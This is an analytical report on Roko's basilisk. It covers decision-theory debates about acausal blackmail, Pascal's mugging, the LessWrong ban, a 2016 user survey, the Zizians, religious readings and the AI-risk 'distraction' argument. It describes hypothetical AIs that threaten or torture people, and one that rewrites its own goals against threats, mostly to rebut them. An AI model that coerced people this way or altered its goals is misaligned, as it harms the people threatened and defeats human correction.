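The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar criticism with a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box and die, because people with that policy save $100 and almost never find a bomb. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends the theory, stressing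 that the prediction and the choice depend on the same decision procedure.

The two sides may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that LessWrong's theories are about which commitments to make, while philosophers usually ask which act to choose. Committing to refuse blackmail can be wise, even though keeping that commitment can be painful, or even irrational, once the threat arrives.

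This dispute matters less for Roko's argument than for blackmail in general, because the AI that would make the threat doesn't exist and so hasn't threatened anyone. Before a threat is made, even causal decision theory recommends committing to refuse, as long as the commitment could influence what the blackmailer does later.

### When a commitment comes too late

A late commitment can seem useless to the agent making it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives an example it calls retro-blackmail, in which a researcher steals an AI's original code. He has a virus that, once released, will cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million, so he will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. The AI can rewrite itself before he decides.

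The AI would benefit from becoming one that refuses. But under causal decision theory, it reasons that the researcher is studying its old code, which nothing it does now can affect. If he concludes from that code that the AI will pay, he will release the virus even if the AI has since rewritten itself to refuse, and it would then lose $150 million instead of $100 million. It might therefore pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher can work this out from the stolen code, so he releases the virus and gets his money.

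A follower of a logical decision theory would accept the rewrite. It would expect the researcher's copy to reason the same way and also decide to rewrite itself, so the researcher would have nothing to gain.

The future superintelligence doesn't have an old copy of anyone's mind, so somebody who hears about the basilisk before deciding to refuse need not fear that they are in the position of the causal AI. If the superintelligence ever reconstructs people from records, it can take into account what they decided after they heard the argument.

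The case also weakens the defender's appeal to timeless reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein found that a self-modifying AI that uses causal decision theory would improve how it handles dilemmas that begin after it rewrites itself, but would treat earlier ones as before. Such an AI could become very good at making and keeping bargains and still have no reason to punish people for choices they made before it existed. The basilisk's builders would probably have to give it a different decision theory from the start for the threat to work.

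*Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an even stronger claim that an AI doesn't control its own original source code, and that nothing could follow a strategy before somebody wrote that code. Supporters of logical decision theories can reply that Alice needs only a correct prediction of Bob, who doesn't exist yet either. But then the threat again depends on people being able to predict the AI correctly.

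### Pascal's mugging and the many possible AIs

Even if each of these objections makes the basilisk less likely, a terrible enough punishment might seem to outweigh them. The same problem arises in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky introduced in 2007 and Bostrom retold as a dialogue in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. However small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make the deal look worthwhile.

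Threats work the same way. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Someone tells it that they control the universe and will destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it hands over a small amount of resources. If the AI thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that this is true, it might comply. It might also change its own goals so that such threats would no longer work on it.

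The traditional answer to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for worshipping the wrong one. Similarly, for every AI that would punish people for not helping it, one can imagine another that would punish people for giving in. The second AI could be a rival of the first or want to discourage blackmail. Donors would also have to guess which project to support, since money that helps create one AI may prevent another from being built.

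Suppose a donation costs you 100 units, and either AI's punishment would cost you a billion. One AI punishes people who don't donate, and the other punishes people who do. If each has a one in a million chance of existing and carrying out its threat, each threat has an expected cost of 1,000 units. The first row of the table shows this case. In the second row, the AI that demands donations is slightly more likely than its opposite:

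| Chance that non-donors suffer | Chance that donors suffer | Expected loss if you donate | Expected loss if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| 1.2 in a million | 1 in a million | 1,100 | 1,200 |

When the chances are equal, the threats cancel out and you save 100 units by keeping your money. But donating becomes the better choice once the difference exceeds one in ten million. If the punishment were a thousand times worse, that threshold would be one in ten billion.

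In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky warned that if the probabilities didn't exactly cancel, the decisions of a carefully calculating AI would be "overwhelmingly dominated by whatever tiny differentials" were left. He thought people would dismiss the mugger's threat, but he did not know how to justify dismissing it to a machine.

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023, printed in the journal *Dialogue* in 2025) offers a justification that keeps the usual expected value rule. It continues Bostrom's story, in which the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss and Pascal gives him a one in ten quadrillion chance of delivering. The offer is then worth 100 days of bliss on average, far more than the wallet is worth. A stranger points out that one of the mugger's friends might give Pascal the same reward because he kept his wallet, and Pascal can't see why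 this is any less likely than the mugger keeping his promise.

Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" response. The mugger tricks Pascal into considering a remote possibility on one side of the choice but not the equally remote ones on the other. They think we can set aside a tiny chance only when something equally likely and equally important balances it. A driver, for example, should take the small harm from exhaust fumes seriously, because driving is more likely to make the climate worse than better. They accept that if the two sides didn't balance, Pascal might have to take the deal.

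This also helps with the problem of exact cancellation. Even if one of the two AIs in the table is slightly more likely than the other, someone who has no idea which one it is has no reason to expect donating to be safer than not donating.

The defender can reply that people do have some idea which kind of AI is more likely. Existing helps an AI achieve nearly any goal, so an AI that rewards its helpers seems more natural than one that punishes them. Roko's version is also much better known than its opposite, which might make it easier for people and AIs to settle on. On the other hand, an AI with decent values would have a reason to discourage blackmail, and Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a friendly AI could act to cancel out its effects. I don't think anyone can say with confidence which of these considerations is stronger, so it seems odd to give away one's savings on a guess.

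Hiller and Hasan also argue that somebody with nearly unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so the mugger's request is evidence that he is lying. This argument works less well against the basilisk, because an AI that doesn't exist yet could need donations. But the mugger at least made an offer, whereas no AI has made Roko's threat, which people thought of themselves.

### Multiplying the conditions

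An even chance for each of the basilisk's six conditions gives 1 in 64, but most of them probably deserve much less than that. The following figures are guesses, chosen to show how the calculation works:

| Condition | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds a superintelligence | 50% |
| Its values allow torture for a good end | 5% |
| It carries out the punishment | 10% |
| People can predict it well enough for their choices to depend on it | 1% |
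| Those people give in to such threats | 10% |
| They are still alive, or it can recreate them | 20% |

Multiplied together, these come to one in two million. Roko's own estimate of about 1 in 500 is 4,000 times as high.

Multiplying the separate chances of each condition is correct only if the conditions are independent, as Hiller and Hasan's stranger notes when he discusses combinations of unlikely events. Otherwise, the calculation has to use the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. For example, if two conditions each have a 10% chance, the chance that both hold is 1% if they are independent, 10% if they always occur together, and zero if they exclude each other.

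Some of the basilisk's conditions probably make others more likely. An AI whose values allow torture for a good end is more likely than other AIs to carry it out. If that chance is 50% instead of 10%, the overall probability rises to one in 400,000. And if Yudkowsky is right that the AI has a motive to punish only when people can predict the punishment, then people could predict it in most cases where the AI punishes. Also raising the chance that they can predict it from 1% to 50% brings the overall probability to one in 8,000.

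Dependence can also lower the total. People who understood a superintelligence well enough to predict it would presumably also understand the reasons to refuse blackmail. If only 0.1% of them gave in, instead of 10%, the total would fall from one in 8,000 to one in 800,000.

None of these probabilities is low enough on its own to show that the threat fails. At one in two million, a selfish person who followed the expected value rule would still give in if the punishment were more than two million times as bad as giving in. The calculation therefore has to be combined with the many-muggers response, or with some other reason not to let tiny probabilities decide everything. It also assigns a probability to giving in, although the person doing the calculation chooses whether to give in.

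### Whether refusal protects ordinary people

Nobody has proved that refusing is the right response to acausal blackmail. LessWrong's article admits that no one has formally solved decision theory or defined an equilibrium without blackmail, in which no agent could gain by making threats. It argues that if a logical decision theory gave in to blackmail, that would be a reason to think it was not the best theory.

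A proof might not apply to people anyway. A program that follows functional decision theory refuses because of its code, whereas a person can accept every argument for refusing and then panic. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* points out that understanding a decision theory, even deeply, is different from implementing it. The commenter offers this as reassurance, because reading about exotic theories doesn't turn a person into Alice. But it also means people can't be sure of the protection that a perfect follower of the theory would have.

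Some forum posts start from this uncertainty and argue that the threat could still work on people. One argument is that superintelligences might agree among themselves not to use threats but leave humans out of the agreement, much as people leave farm animals out of theirs. Another is that critics agree the threat fails but disagree about why, and that none of their objections is decisive.

The comparison with animals is a fair reply to anyone who relies on superintelligences being polite to each other. But people don't control cattle by expecting them to predict what farmers will do decades later, and the less people understand, the less an AI could achieve with a threat they have to deduce for themselves. The lack of a single decisive objection is also weak evidence for the basilisk. The threat works only if all its conditions hold, so several objections that are each only probably right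 can together make it very unlikely.

At least one of these posts concludes that a rational person who took the threat seriously would try to speed up AI. That is what the imagined blackmailer wants, and a blackmailer has a reason to make threats only if people respond this way.

In the 2023 post *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the LessWrong user Raemon says the short answer to whether to worry is "no". He suggests that people who have been distressed about it for more than a week consider four possibilities: acausal extortion may be unlikely, it may be likely and preventable, it may be likely and impossible to prevent, or it may be likely but thinking about it mostly makes a person more vulnerable. Continuing to look for something to do about it would help only if it is likely and preventable.

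## How the punishment argument spread, and the view that it is religion

Roko's argument persuaded very few of its first readers, and it would probably be an obscure forum post today if Eliezer Yudkowsky had ignored it. Instead he replied with a furious comment, partly in capitals, that said "Listen to me very closely, you idiot". He told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thoughts could give them a motive to carry out their threats. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky deleted the post and all the discussion under it within four hours.

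Yudkowsky wanted to spare people nightmares and worried about giving distant superintelligences a reason to hurt anyone. He doubted that anybody foolish enough to think about this knew enough to put themselves in danger. In his deletion notice, he claimed that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, as he hoped it was.

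### Five years of silence

The ban lasted until October 2015. One user who objected to it tried blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers every time a moderator censored a post. The user believed the emails might encourage harmful regulation and make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Other users took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky didn't give in. He had told people to respond to blackmail by an AI in the same way.

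Roko deleted everything he had written on the site and left. When he came back briefly some months later, he wrote, "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas."

The discussions that moderators removed consisted mostly of counterarguments, so the ban made it harder for frightened people to find out why most critics thought they were safe. Some of these frightened people wrote to the editors of RationalWiki, almost the only website discussing the subject, and said they knew the idea was silly but couldn't stop worrying about it. The editors got enough of these emails that they wrote a separate article on the basilisk, including a section of advice for upset readers.

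RationalWiki also did a lot to spread the belief that LessWrong's users accepted the argument. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor wrote there, "Yes they really do believe that", apparently because of Yudkowsky's reaction. RationalWiki's editors also thought Roko wanted people to support the AI project he was criticising. LessWrong banned discussion of the argument on its site, so these mistakes went largely uncorrected for years.

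Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake". On Reddit, he explained that he had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured would immediately publish it. He said it had been obvious to him that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition would never torture anyone, but he worried that a different version of the argument might work. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2010, when he hoped the argument was false and doubted that anyone was in danger. But readers at the time saw him writing in capitals about superintelligences doing "extremely evil things", and understandably concluded that he thought Roko's argument had some merit.

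### When secrecy helps

Yudkowsky was trying to follow a general rule about information hazards, which is that people shouldn't publish ideas that might hurt whoever learns them. This is clearly sensible for some information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. Somebody who wants to make the virus may need the sequence, so keeping it secret protects everyone else.

If Roko's argument had been sound, secrecy might have protected people in a similar way. But a false argument can also be hazardous if it is frightening enough, and then secrecy can make things worse. A ban also removes the rebuttals needed by people who have already heard the argument, and suggests to them that the danger is real.

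A ban can attract readers as well. Suppose 5,000 people would have read Roko's post if it had stayed up, and 1% of them, or 50 people, would have worried about it for a week. Suppose also that the ban helped the argument reach a million people. Then the ban did more harm than good if more than one in 20,000 of them worried that much.

Bensinger, whose 2015 post on misconceptions about the basilisk appeared when LessWrong lifted the ban, argued that Yudkowsky's response made no sense. If someone might have been able to repair the argument, Yudkowsky shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public, and if nobody could, he had little reason to keep banning it. Still, the episode is weak evidence that suppressing information usually fails, because when a moderator quietly removes something dangerous and nobody notices, the case never becomes famous.

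### A frightened community?

In July 2014 the columnist David Auerbach introduced the argument to readers of Slate as "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He thought it could threaten only people who accepted its premises, but wrote that at least some members of LessWrong accepted all of them. He quoted a friend's suggestion that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". According to Auerbach, Yudkowsky said that Roko had given several users nightmares and driven them to the point of breakdown.

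The best-known comments from 2010 support a weaker version of that last claim. Roko mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute who had terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky referred in his notice to psychological damage to "some readers". Neither mentioned a breakdown in these comments, though someone may have in a comment that has since disappeared.

Bensinger mainly complained that Auerbach had described the LessWrong community as frightened without finding out how many of its members were. Almost anyone could post on the site, so Roko's post didn't show that other users agreed with his argument, and most of those who replied did not. The ban was evidence only of what one moderator thought. Bensinger also noted that RationalWiki said people used the basilisk to raise money, but gave no example of anyone doing so. Other websites then repeated the claim. Business Insider, for instance,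 told readers that the moral was to help the robots or be killed by them.

Bensinger was right about the evidence, but some people did take the argument seriously. RationalWiki quotes Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, as saying in 2013 that people were "foolish" not to. The emails from worried readers were presumably genuine too. Gwern, a longtime LessWrong user, said that only a few users seemed to take it very seriously, which is probably the fairest summary.

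### From forbidden post to running joke

By November 2014 the argument was well known enough for the webcomic xkcd to mention it in the hidden text of a cartoon about keeping an AI in a box. In the LessWrong discussion *Todays xkcd*, users joked about being "rokorolled". One suggested that the site publish what its members really thought, because people who looked up the basilisk were finding RationalWiki's article first. LessWrong did so almost a year later.

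The singer Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" and said that an AI would torture the character forever, but that she was also a bit like Marie Antoinette. In 2018 Elon Musk made the same pun on Twitter and got in touch with Grimes. She said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke, and they became a couple. This made the basilisk celebrity news, and The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* used the romance to introduce readers to Newcomb's problem.

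The press release for a later Grimes song, "We Appreciate Power", said that future AI overlords would be less likely to delete the offspring of people who listened to the song. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on an AI in case it punishes those who didn't help. Both jokes use the version of the argument in which people should obey the machine, but Roko himself concluded that nobody should build it.

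Unsurprisingly, the reversed version spread better. Roko's was a technical objection to an AI design proposal that few people outside LessWrong had heard of. The reversed version is a threat to whoever hears it, which makes it a much better story to tell. The ban is also part of the appeal, and IFLScience has presented the argument as a banned thought experiment that people might regret reading about.

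### What the 2016 survey found

The best figures on belief and distress come from a survey of LessWrong's users and former users in 2016. It had 3,083 respondents, and 1,606 of them said whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 8.8% had, another 11.8% had but said they worried about everything, and 79.4% had not. The question counted even a second of anxiety, so a separate question about the longest time people had spent worrying is more useful:

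| Longest time spent worrying | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | 47.0% |
| From a few seconds to an hour | 711 | 46.8% |
| One to three days | 68 | 4.5% |
| A week or a month | 17 | 1.1% |
| More than a month | 8 | 0.5% |

The answers to the two questions are somewhat inconsistent. Only about a fifth of respondents reported any anxiety, but more than half said they had worried for at least a few seconds. Some people may think of anxiety as more serious than worry, or may have counted time spent just thinking about the argument as worry. Whatever the reason, small changes in wording evidently made a big difference, so the 8.8% is only a rough estimate.

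Only 75 people, or 5.1%, said Roko's argument was correct, and eight of them had also said they didn't know what the argument was. Another 23.1% thought it was correct in some sense but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 71.8% rejected it. A few people in most surveys give silly answers, so the true share of believers could be well below 5%.

The survey also partly tests the remark in Slate about autism. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders, and especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, made a much bigger difference. That makes sense if the argument mainly troubles people who struggle to dismiss unpleasant thoughts, whatever they think of the decision theory.

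Some critics suspected that Yudkowsky's institute was profiting from the fear. People who thought the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but so were people who had merely worried about the argument. The most likely explanation is that people interested in the risks from AI more often come across the basilisk and more often give money to organisations working on those risks. The believers gave $6,601, about 5% of the total, which was roughly their share of the respondents.

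Respondents chose to take the survey, so the percentages may not represent LessWrong's readers. People who found the basilisk very upsetting might have left LessWrong years earlier, as Roko did, or avoided a survey with a whole section about it, which would make the figures too low. People who found the subject fascinating may have been especially keen to answer, which would make the figures too high. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so the survey doesn't show that 8.8% of LessWrong's readers had been anxious, let alone 8.8% of everyone who had heard the argument.

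The counts are more informative than the percentages, which self-selection could have skewed. If the answers were honest, 25 people had worried about the basilisk for a week or longer, four of them for years. The survey therefore supports the claim that the argument seriously distressed a small number of people, but not that it terrified a community.

### Ziz LaSota

In 2025 The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger and the alleged leader of a small group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. It quoted her blog, where she wrote that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, she "would be tortured until the end of the universe" by a coalition of unfriendly AIs.

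Investigators have linked the group to six deaths, but the public evidence doesn't show that the basilisk caused any of them. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported in November that LaSota would defend herself against federal gun charges. In June, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged another member of the group with killing her parents in 2022 (Ramer, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). LaSota was arrested during that investigation on charges of obstructing the police and disorderly conduct. WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence* quotes her lawyer calling her "wholly and unequivocally innocent" of those charges.

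The fear LaSota described on her blog also differs from the one in Roko's post. Roko imagined a friendly AI that punished people for doing too little to save the world, whereas LaSota feared that unfriendly AIs would punish her for trying to save it. Roko's idea may well have led to hers, since both involve machines that torture people for their earlier choices. But believing Roko's argument would not, by itself, have given her a reason to expect punishment from unfriendly AIs.

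The Nation (2025) found that members of the group cited anarchism, libertarianism and veganism at various times to justify their actions, but always feared that AI would wipe out humanity. Many people who have never worried about the basilisk share that fear. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, told the Times that believing AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone is already partway to a doomsday cult.

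In the 2016 survey alone, 1,521 people said they knew what the basilisk was, and millions more have probably heard of it since. If it makes people violent at all, the effect must be extremely weak. It could still have mattered to one person who was already isolated and frightened, but somebody would have to show how the fear led to a particular decision, and reports of what LaSota wrote on her blog don't show that.

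### The case for calling it religion

Many people who hear about the basilisk immediately think of hell. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* describes the basilisk as basically the deal most religions offer, with an all-powerful, benevolent being and a penalty for not believing in it. RationalWiki claims that the argument makes a lot more sense with "God" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" in place of "acausal trade".

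The anthropologist Beth Singler developed this comparison into an academic argument. She announced her research in a blog post called *dont read this post* (Singler, 2016), a joke about the danger of learning about the basilisk. In the resulting paper, *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018), she treats the thought experiment and the reaction to it as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form even though the people who hold them don't think of themselves as religious.

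Singler considers the case significant because LessWrong's users were openly hostile to religion. They hoped to perfect human rationality, mocked believers as "Goddists", and worked on a technology most people consider secular. Yet they discussed an all-knowing judge who might punish them after death, and their founder responded by suppressing a forbidden text. If people who reject religion this firmly still produce something so similar to it, perhaps religious ways of thinking don't depend on believing in God.

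Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: the writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected people to receive purified bodies to live in it. Geraci finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writers of such books, were frustrated by the limits of the human body and hoped that people would one day upload their minds into machines.

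In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci called these beliefs "ubiquitous" in public discussions of robotics and AI. Geraci and Robinson argue that engineers and entrepreneurs who promise people immortality as uploaded minds are doing religious work, whatever they call it. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) says the dream is still current and describes it as the promise that technology will repair a broken world and free the mind from a mortal body.

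Geraci's three elements can also be used to compare the two scenarios in this report's title:

| Element | End of work | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | People spend their lives at jobs they would rather not do | People die every day whom an AI could have saved |
| A heavenly new world | Nearly free goods and unlimited leisure | Plenty for most people and torment for some |
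| New bodies | Not required | Simulations of the dead |

The basilisk fits all three, and the hopeful version of the end of work fits two. In Genesis, God punishes Adam by making him work for his food, so a world where nobody has to work would undo that punishment. A paradise without work and a hell run by a machine can also look like the two outcomes of a last judgment, and Roko's post contained both.

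### Where the comparison is weaker

The comparison with religion explains well why the basilisk is memorable, but it is less convincing as an account of what LessWrong's users believed. Their supposed prophet rejected the argument, most respondents in the 2016 survey thought it was wrong, and nobody has produced an example of someone using it to collect money. Singler could reply that implicit religion is about the form of people's hopes and fears, so a community can have one without agreeing on a creed. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the popular one that atheists accidentally invented a god and started worshipping it.

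Another problem is that almost any prediction of enormous change resembles an apocalypse in some way. During the Cold War, people feared that nuclear weapons would destroy a corrupt world, and some hoped that a better one would follow. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, Geraci mentions the anxieties of that period alongside those of medieval Europe. But the missiles existed, and the resemblance to the Book of Revelation didn't make them less dangerous. If true and false warnings both look apocalyptic, we can't use that resemblance to tell them apart.

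Geraci also gives a more practical reason for doubt in *Engineering Prophecies*, observing that books of prophecy have a poor record of bringing about an apocalypse and that a machine able to answer your email is a long way from a godlike one. This is a fair point about uploading and immortality. It counts for less against the end of work, which needs only machines that do people's jobs well and cheaply, and answering email is a large part of some jobs.

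### Expectations learned from stories

A related claim is that people's expectations of AI come from fiction. Geraci (2007), in *Robots and the Sacred in Science and Science Fiction*, finds that characters in science fiction are both frightened of robots and attracted to them. The theologian Rudolf Otto had described a similar mix of fear and attraction in the experience of the holy. Readers who have read many of these stories may feel the same way about real machines.

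Stories can affect how likely something feels. One LessWrong user had always thought the probability of hell was ludicrously small, but it seemed to go up as he read the sermon about hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, even though he knew that a novel was no evidence. But the details that make a story convincing should make it seem less likely. "An AI will hurt people" must be at least as likely as "a benevolent AI will torture people who gave less than all their spare money to charity", because the second is a special case of the first. Most people find the detailed version easier to picture, and can easily mistake this ease for probability.

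It is much harder to show that fiction determines what people in general expect. People who read a lot of science fiction are often interested in technology already, so a link between their reading and their opinions wouldn't prove that the reading came first. Writers also borrow from engineers. Vonnegut got the idea for his automated factory from a machine he had seen at General Electric, so his novel wasn't the reason real factories came to resemble the one in it.

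### When an idea's origin matters

Even if both scenarios came from religion and fiction, they could still be true. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor source of information about molecules, but chemists know from experiments that benzene is a ring.

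People sometimes use the basilisk to commit this fallacy. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* brings up the basilisk while criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that warns against building superintelligence. The post calls the belief "even more unhinged than it sounds" and points out that it comes from Yudkowsky's website. But Yudkowsky rejected Roko's argument, and the book's warning doesn't depend on it, since an AI could kill everyone regardless of who had donated. The argument's appearance on his website therefore doesn't show that the book is mistaken.

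Still, an idea's origin can be relevant when people would believe it whether or not it was true. For example, someone might give a scenario a 1 in 1,000 chance and then learn that many people believe in it. If people would come to believe it 90% of the time when it was true and only 10% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 1 in 112. If they would believe it 30% of the time either way, perhaps because it reminds them of hell, their belief is not evidence for it and the estimate should not change.

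It should not fall below 1 in 1,000, though. If a clock shows noon and you then discover that it has stopped, you lose your reason for thinking it is noon, but you would need another clock to learn that it isn't. Similarly, showing that a belief came from religion can cancel the support it gets from being popular, but does not affect any independent evidence for it.

The basilisk does badly on this test. Its fame depends on a ban, a frightening name and a resemblance to hell, all of which would have helped a false argument spread just as well. The version that spread furthest was not the one Roko defended, which suggests that people passed it on because it was a good story and not because they had checked it. Its fame is therefore no reason to believe it, and neither is the fear it causes. No observations support it either, since there is no punishing AI to observe.

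Roko seems to have taken his reasoning mostly from decision theory. Comparing it to religion does little to refute it, because philosophers' disagreement about Newcomb's problem doesn't depend on the idea of hell. Bensinger similarly complains that the mocking tone of some articles could make readers think the underlying questions about rational choice are a joke too. The good reasons for rejecting the argument concern what an AI would gain by punishing people and what people could know about it in advance, and they hold whether or not the argument resembles religion.

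The end of work is the more plausible scenario, but not because people have been more careful about it. Norbert Wiener expected automation to cause terrible unemployment in the 1950s or 1960s, and the committee on the Triple Revolution believed in 1964 that it had already started. Intelligent people have wrongly believed before that machines were about to make workers unnecessary, so the fact that many people believe it now is weak evidence. Some of them also run companies that sell AI, which gives them a motive to say it can replace workers even if it can't.

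But belief in the end of work can rest on evidence rather than on authority or imagination. AI's success rate on freelance projects rose sharply in about a year, a result that doesn't depend on Genesis or *R.U.R.* If the rate had barely moved, the pessimists' case would be much weaker. Economists can also check whether wages and employment are falling, and so far those figures support the pessimists much less than the freelance results do.

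The religious origin is a bigger problem for the hopeful version, in which people without jobs all live comfortably and happily. Evidence that machines can do people's work doesn't show that the machines' owners will share the proceeds, or that anyone will enjoy having nothing they need to do. People have hoped for a paradise without work for thousands of years, with no evidence that one was coming, so the idea's appeal shouldn't make anybody more confident that AI will provide it.

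## Whether these scenarios distract from harms already happening

A scenario can be plausible and still get more attention than it deserves. Many critics made this complaint in 2023, after leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the journal *Nature*, described researchers and ethicists as frustrated by "the doomsday talk dominating debates about AI". It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

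Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

Some critics, such as the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, take the long-term risks seriously. But AlgorithmWatch complains in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while today's models urgently need governing.

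### Three premises

The argument needs three premises: attention is limited, talk of speculative catastrophes takes some of it, and near-term harms get less attention as a result. The first is hard to deny. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by four AI researchers, points out that institutions have finite attention, just as people do. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the scarcity is only apparent and that safety is not an either-or issue, but a parliament has a limited number of sitting days, however many issues it cares about.

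The other two premises don't follow from the first. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year, two of them on fraud committed with AI. If the committee responds to worries about extinction by replacing two hearings on fishing with two more on AI, it still holds both fraud hearings. If it instead replaces one of the fraud hearings with one on extinction, it spends half as much time on fraud. We need evidence to know which happens more often.

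In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from articles, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

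Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for both that growth and the extra worry about extinction. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have long dominated debates about their own industries, and tobacco and energy companies did so by playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that AI companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. Google took its image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. That same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophes caused by the largest models.

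They conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, an engineer who spends a month removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the distraction is obvious, but much of it relies on single examples. The veto is now a weak example because California has since adopted another law on the largest models, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but a critic might have chosen different examples.

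### Thorstad's version

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, defends a version that is harder to refute. Swoboda and colleagues summarise his 2024 blog post as arguing that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harm they already cause, and that political leaders use such talk to divert attention from their own failures. If he is right, the people able to act against fraud would have an excuse not to, even if the public worried about it as much as ever.

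In an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said he wanted people to spend more time and money on pressing problems that affect the world today. By that standard, AI safety might be competing for money with malaria nets as well as with research on biased software.

The best example to support his argument is probably the AI summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were the best way to deal with those issues. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to one on climate, which would naturally focus on global warming and not air pollution. To show that the summit was a distraction,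 somebody would need evidence that Britain would otherwise have held one about fairness, or that ministers later used the summit as a reason to refuse some protection.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the summit and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute has received, and argues that so much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. It then disputes one of the two main arguments for that concern, that advanced AIs would tend to seek power.

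The dispute therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is. People call a fire drill a waste of time only if they think a fire isn't worth preparing for. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a billion will disagree about whether the summit was a distraction, even if they agree about everything that happened there.

### What frightening headlines do to readers

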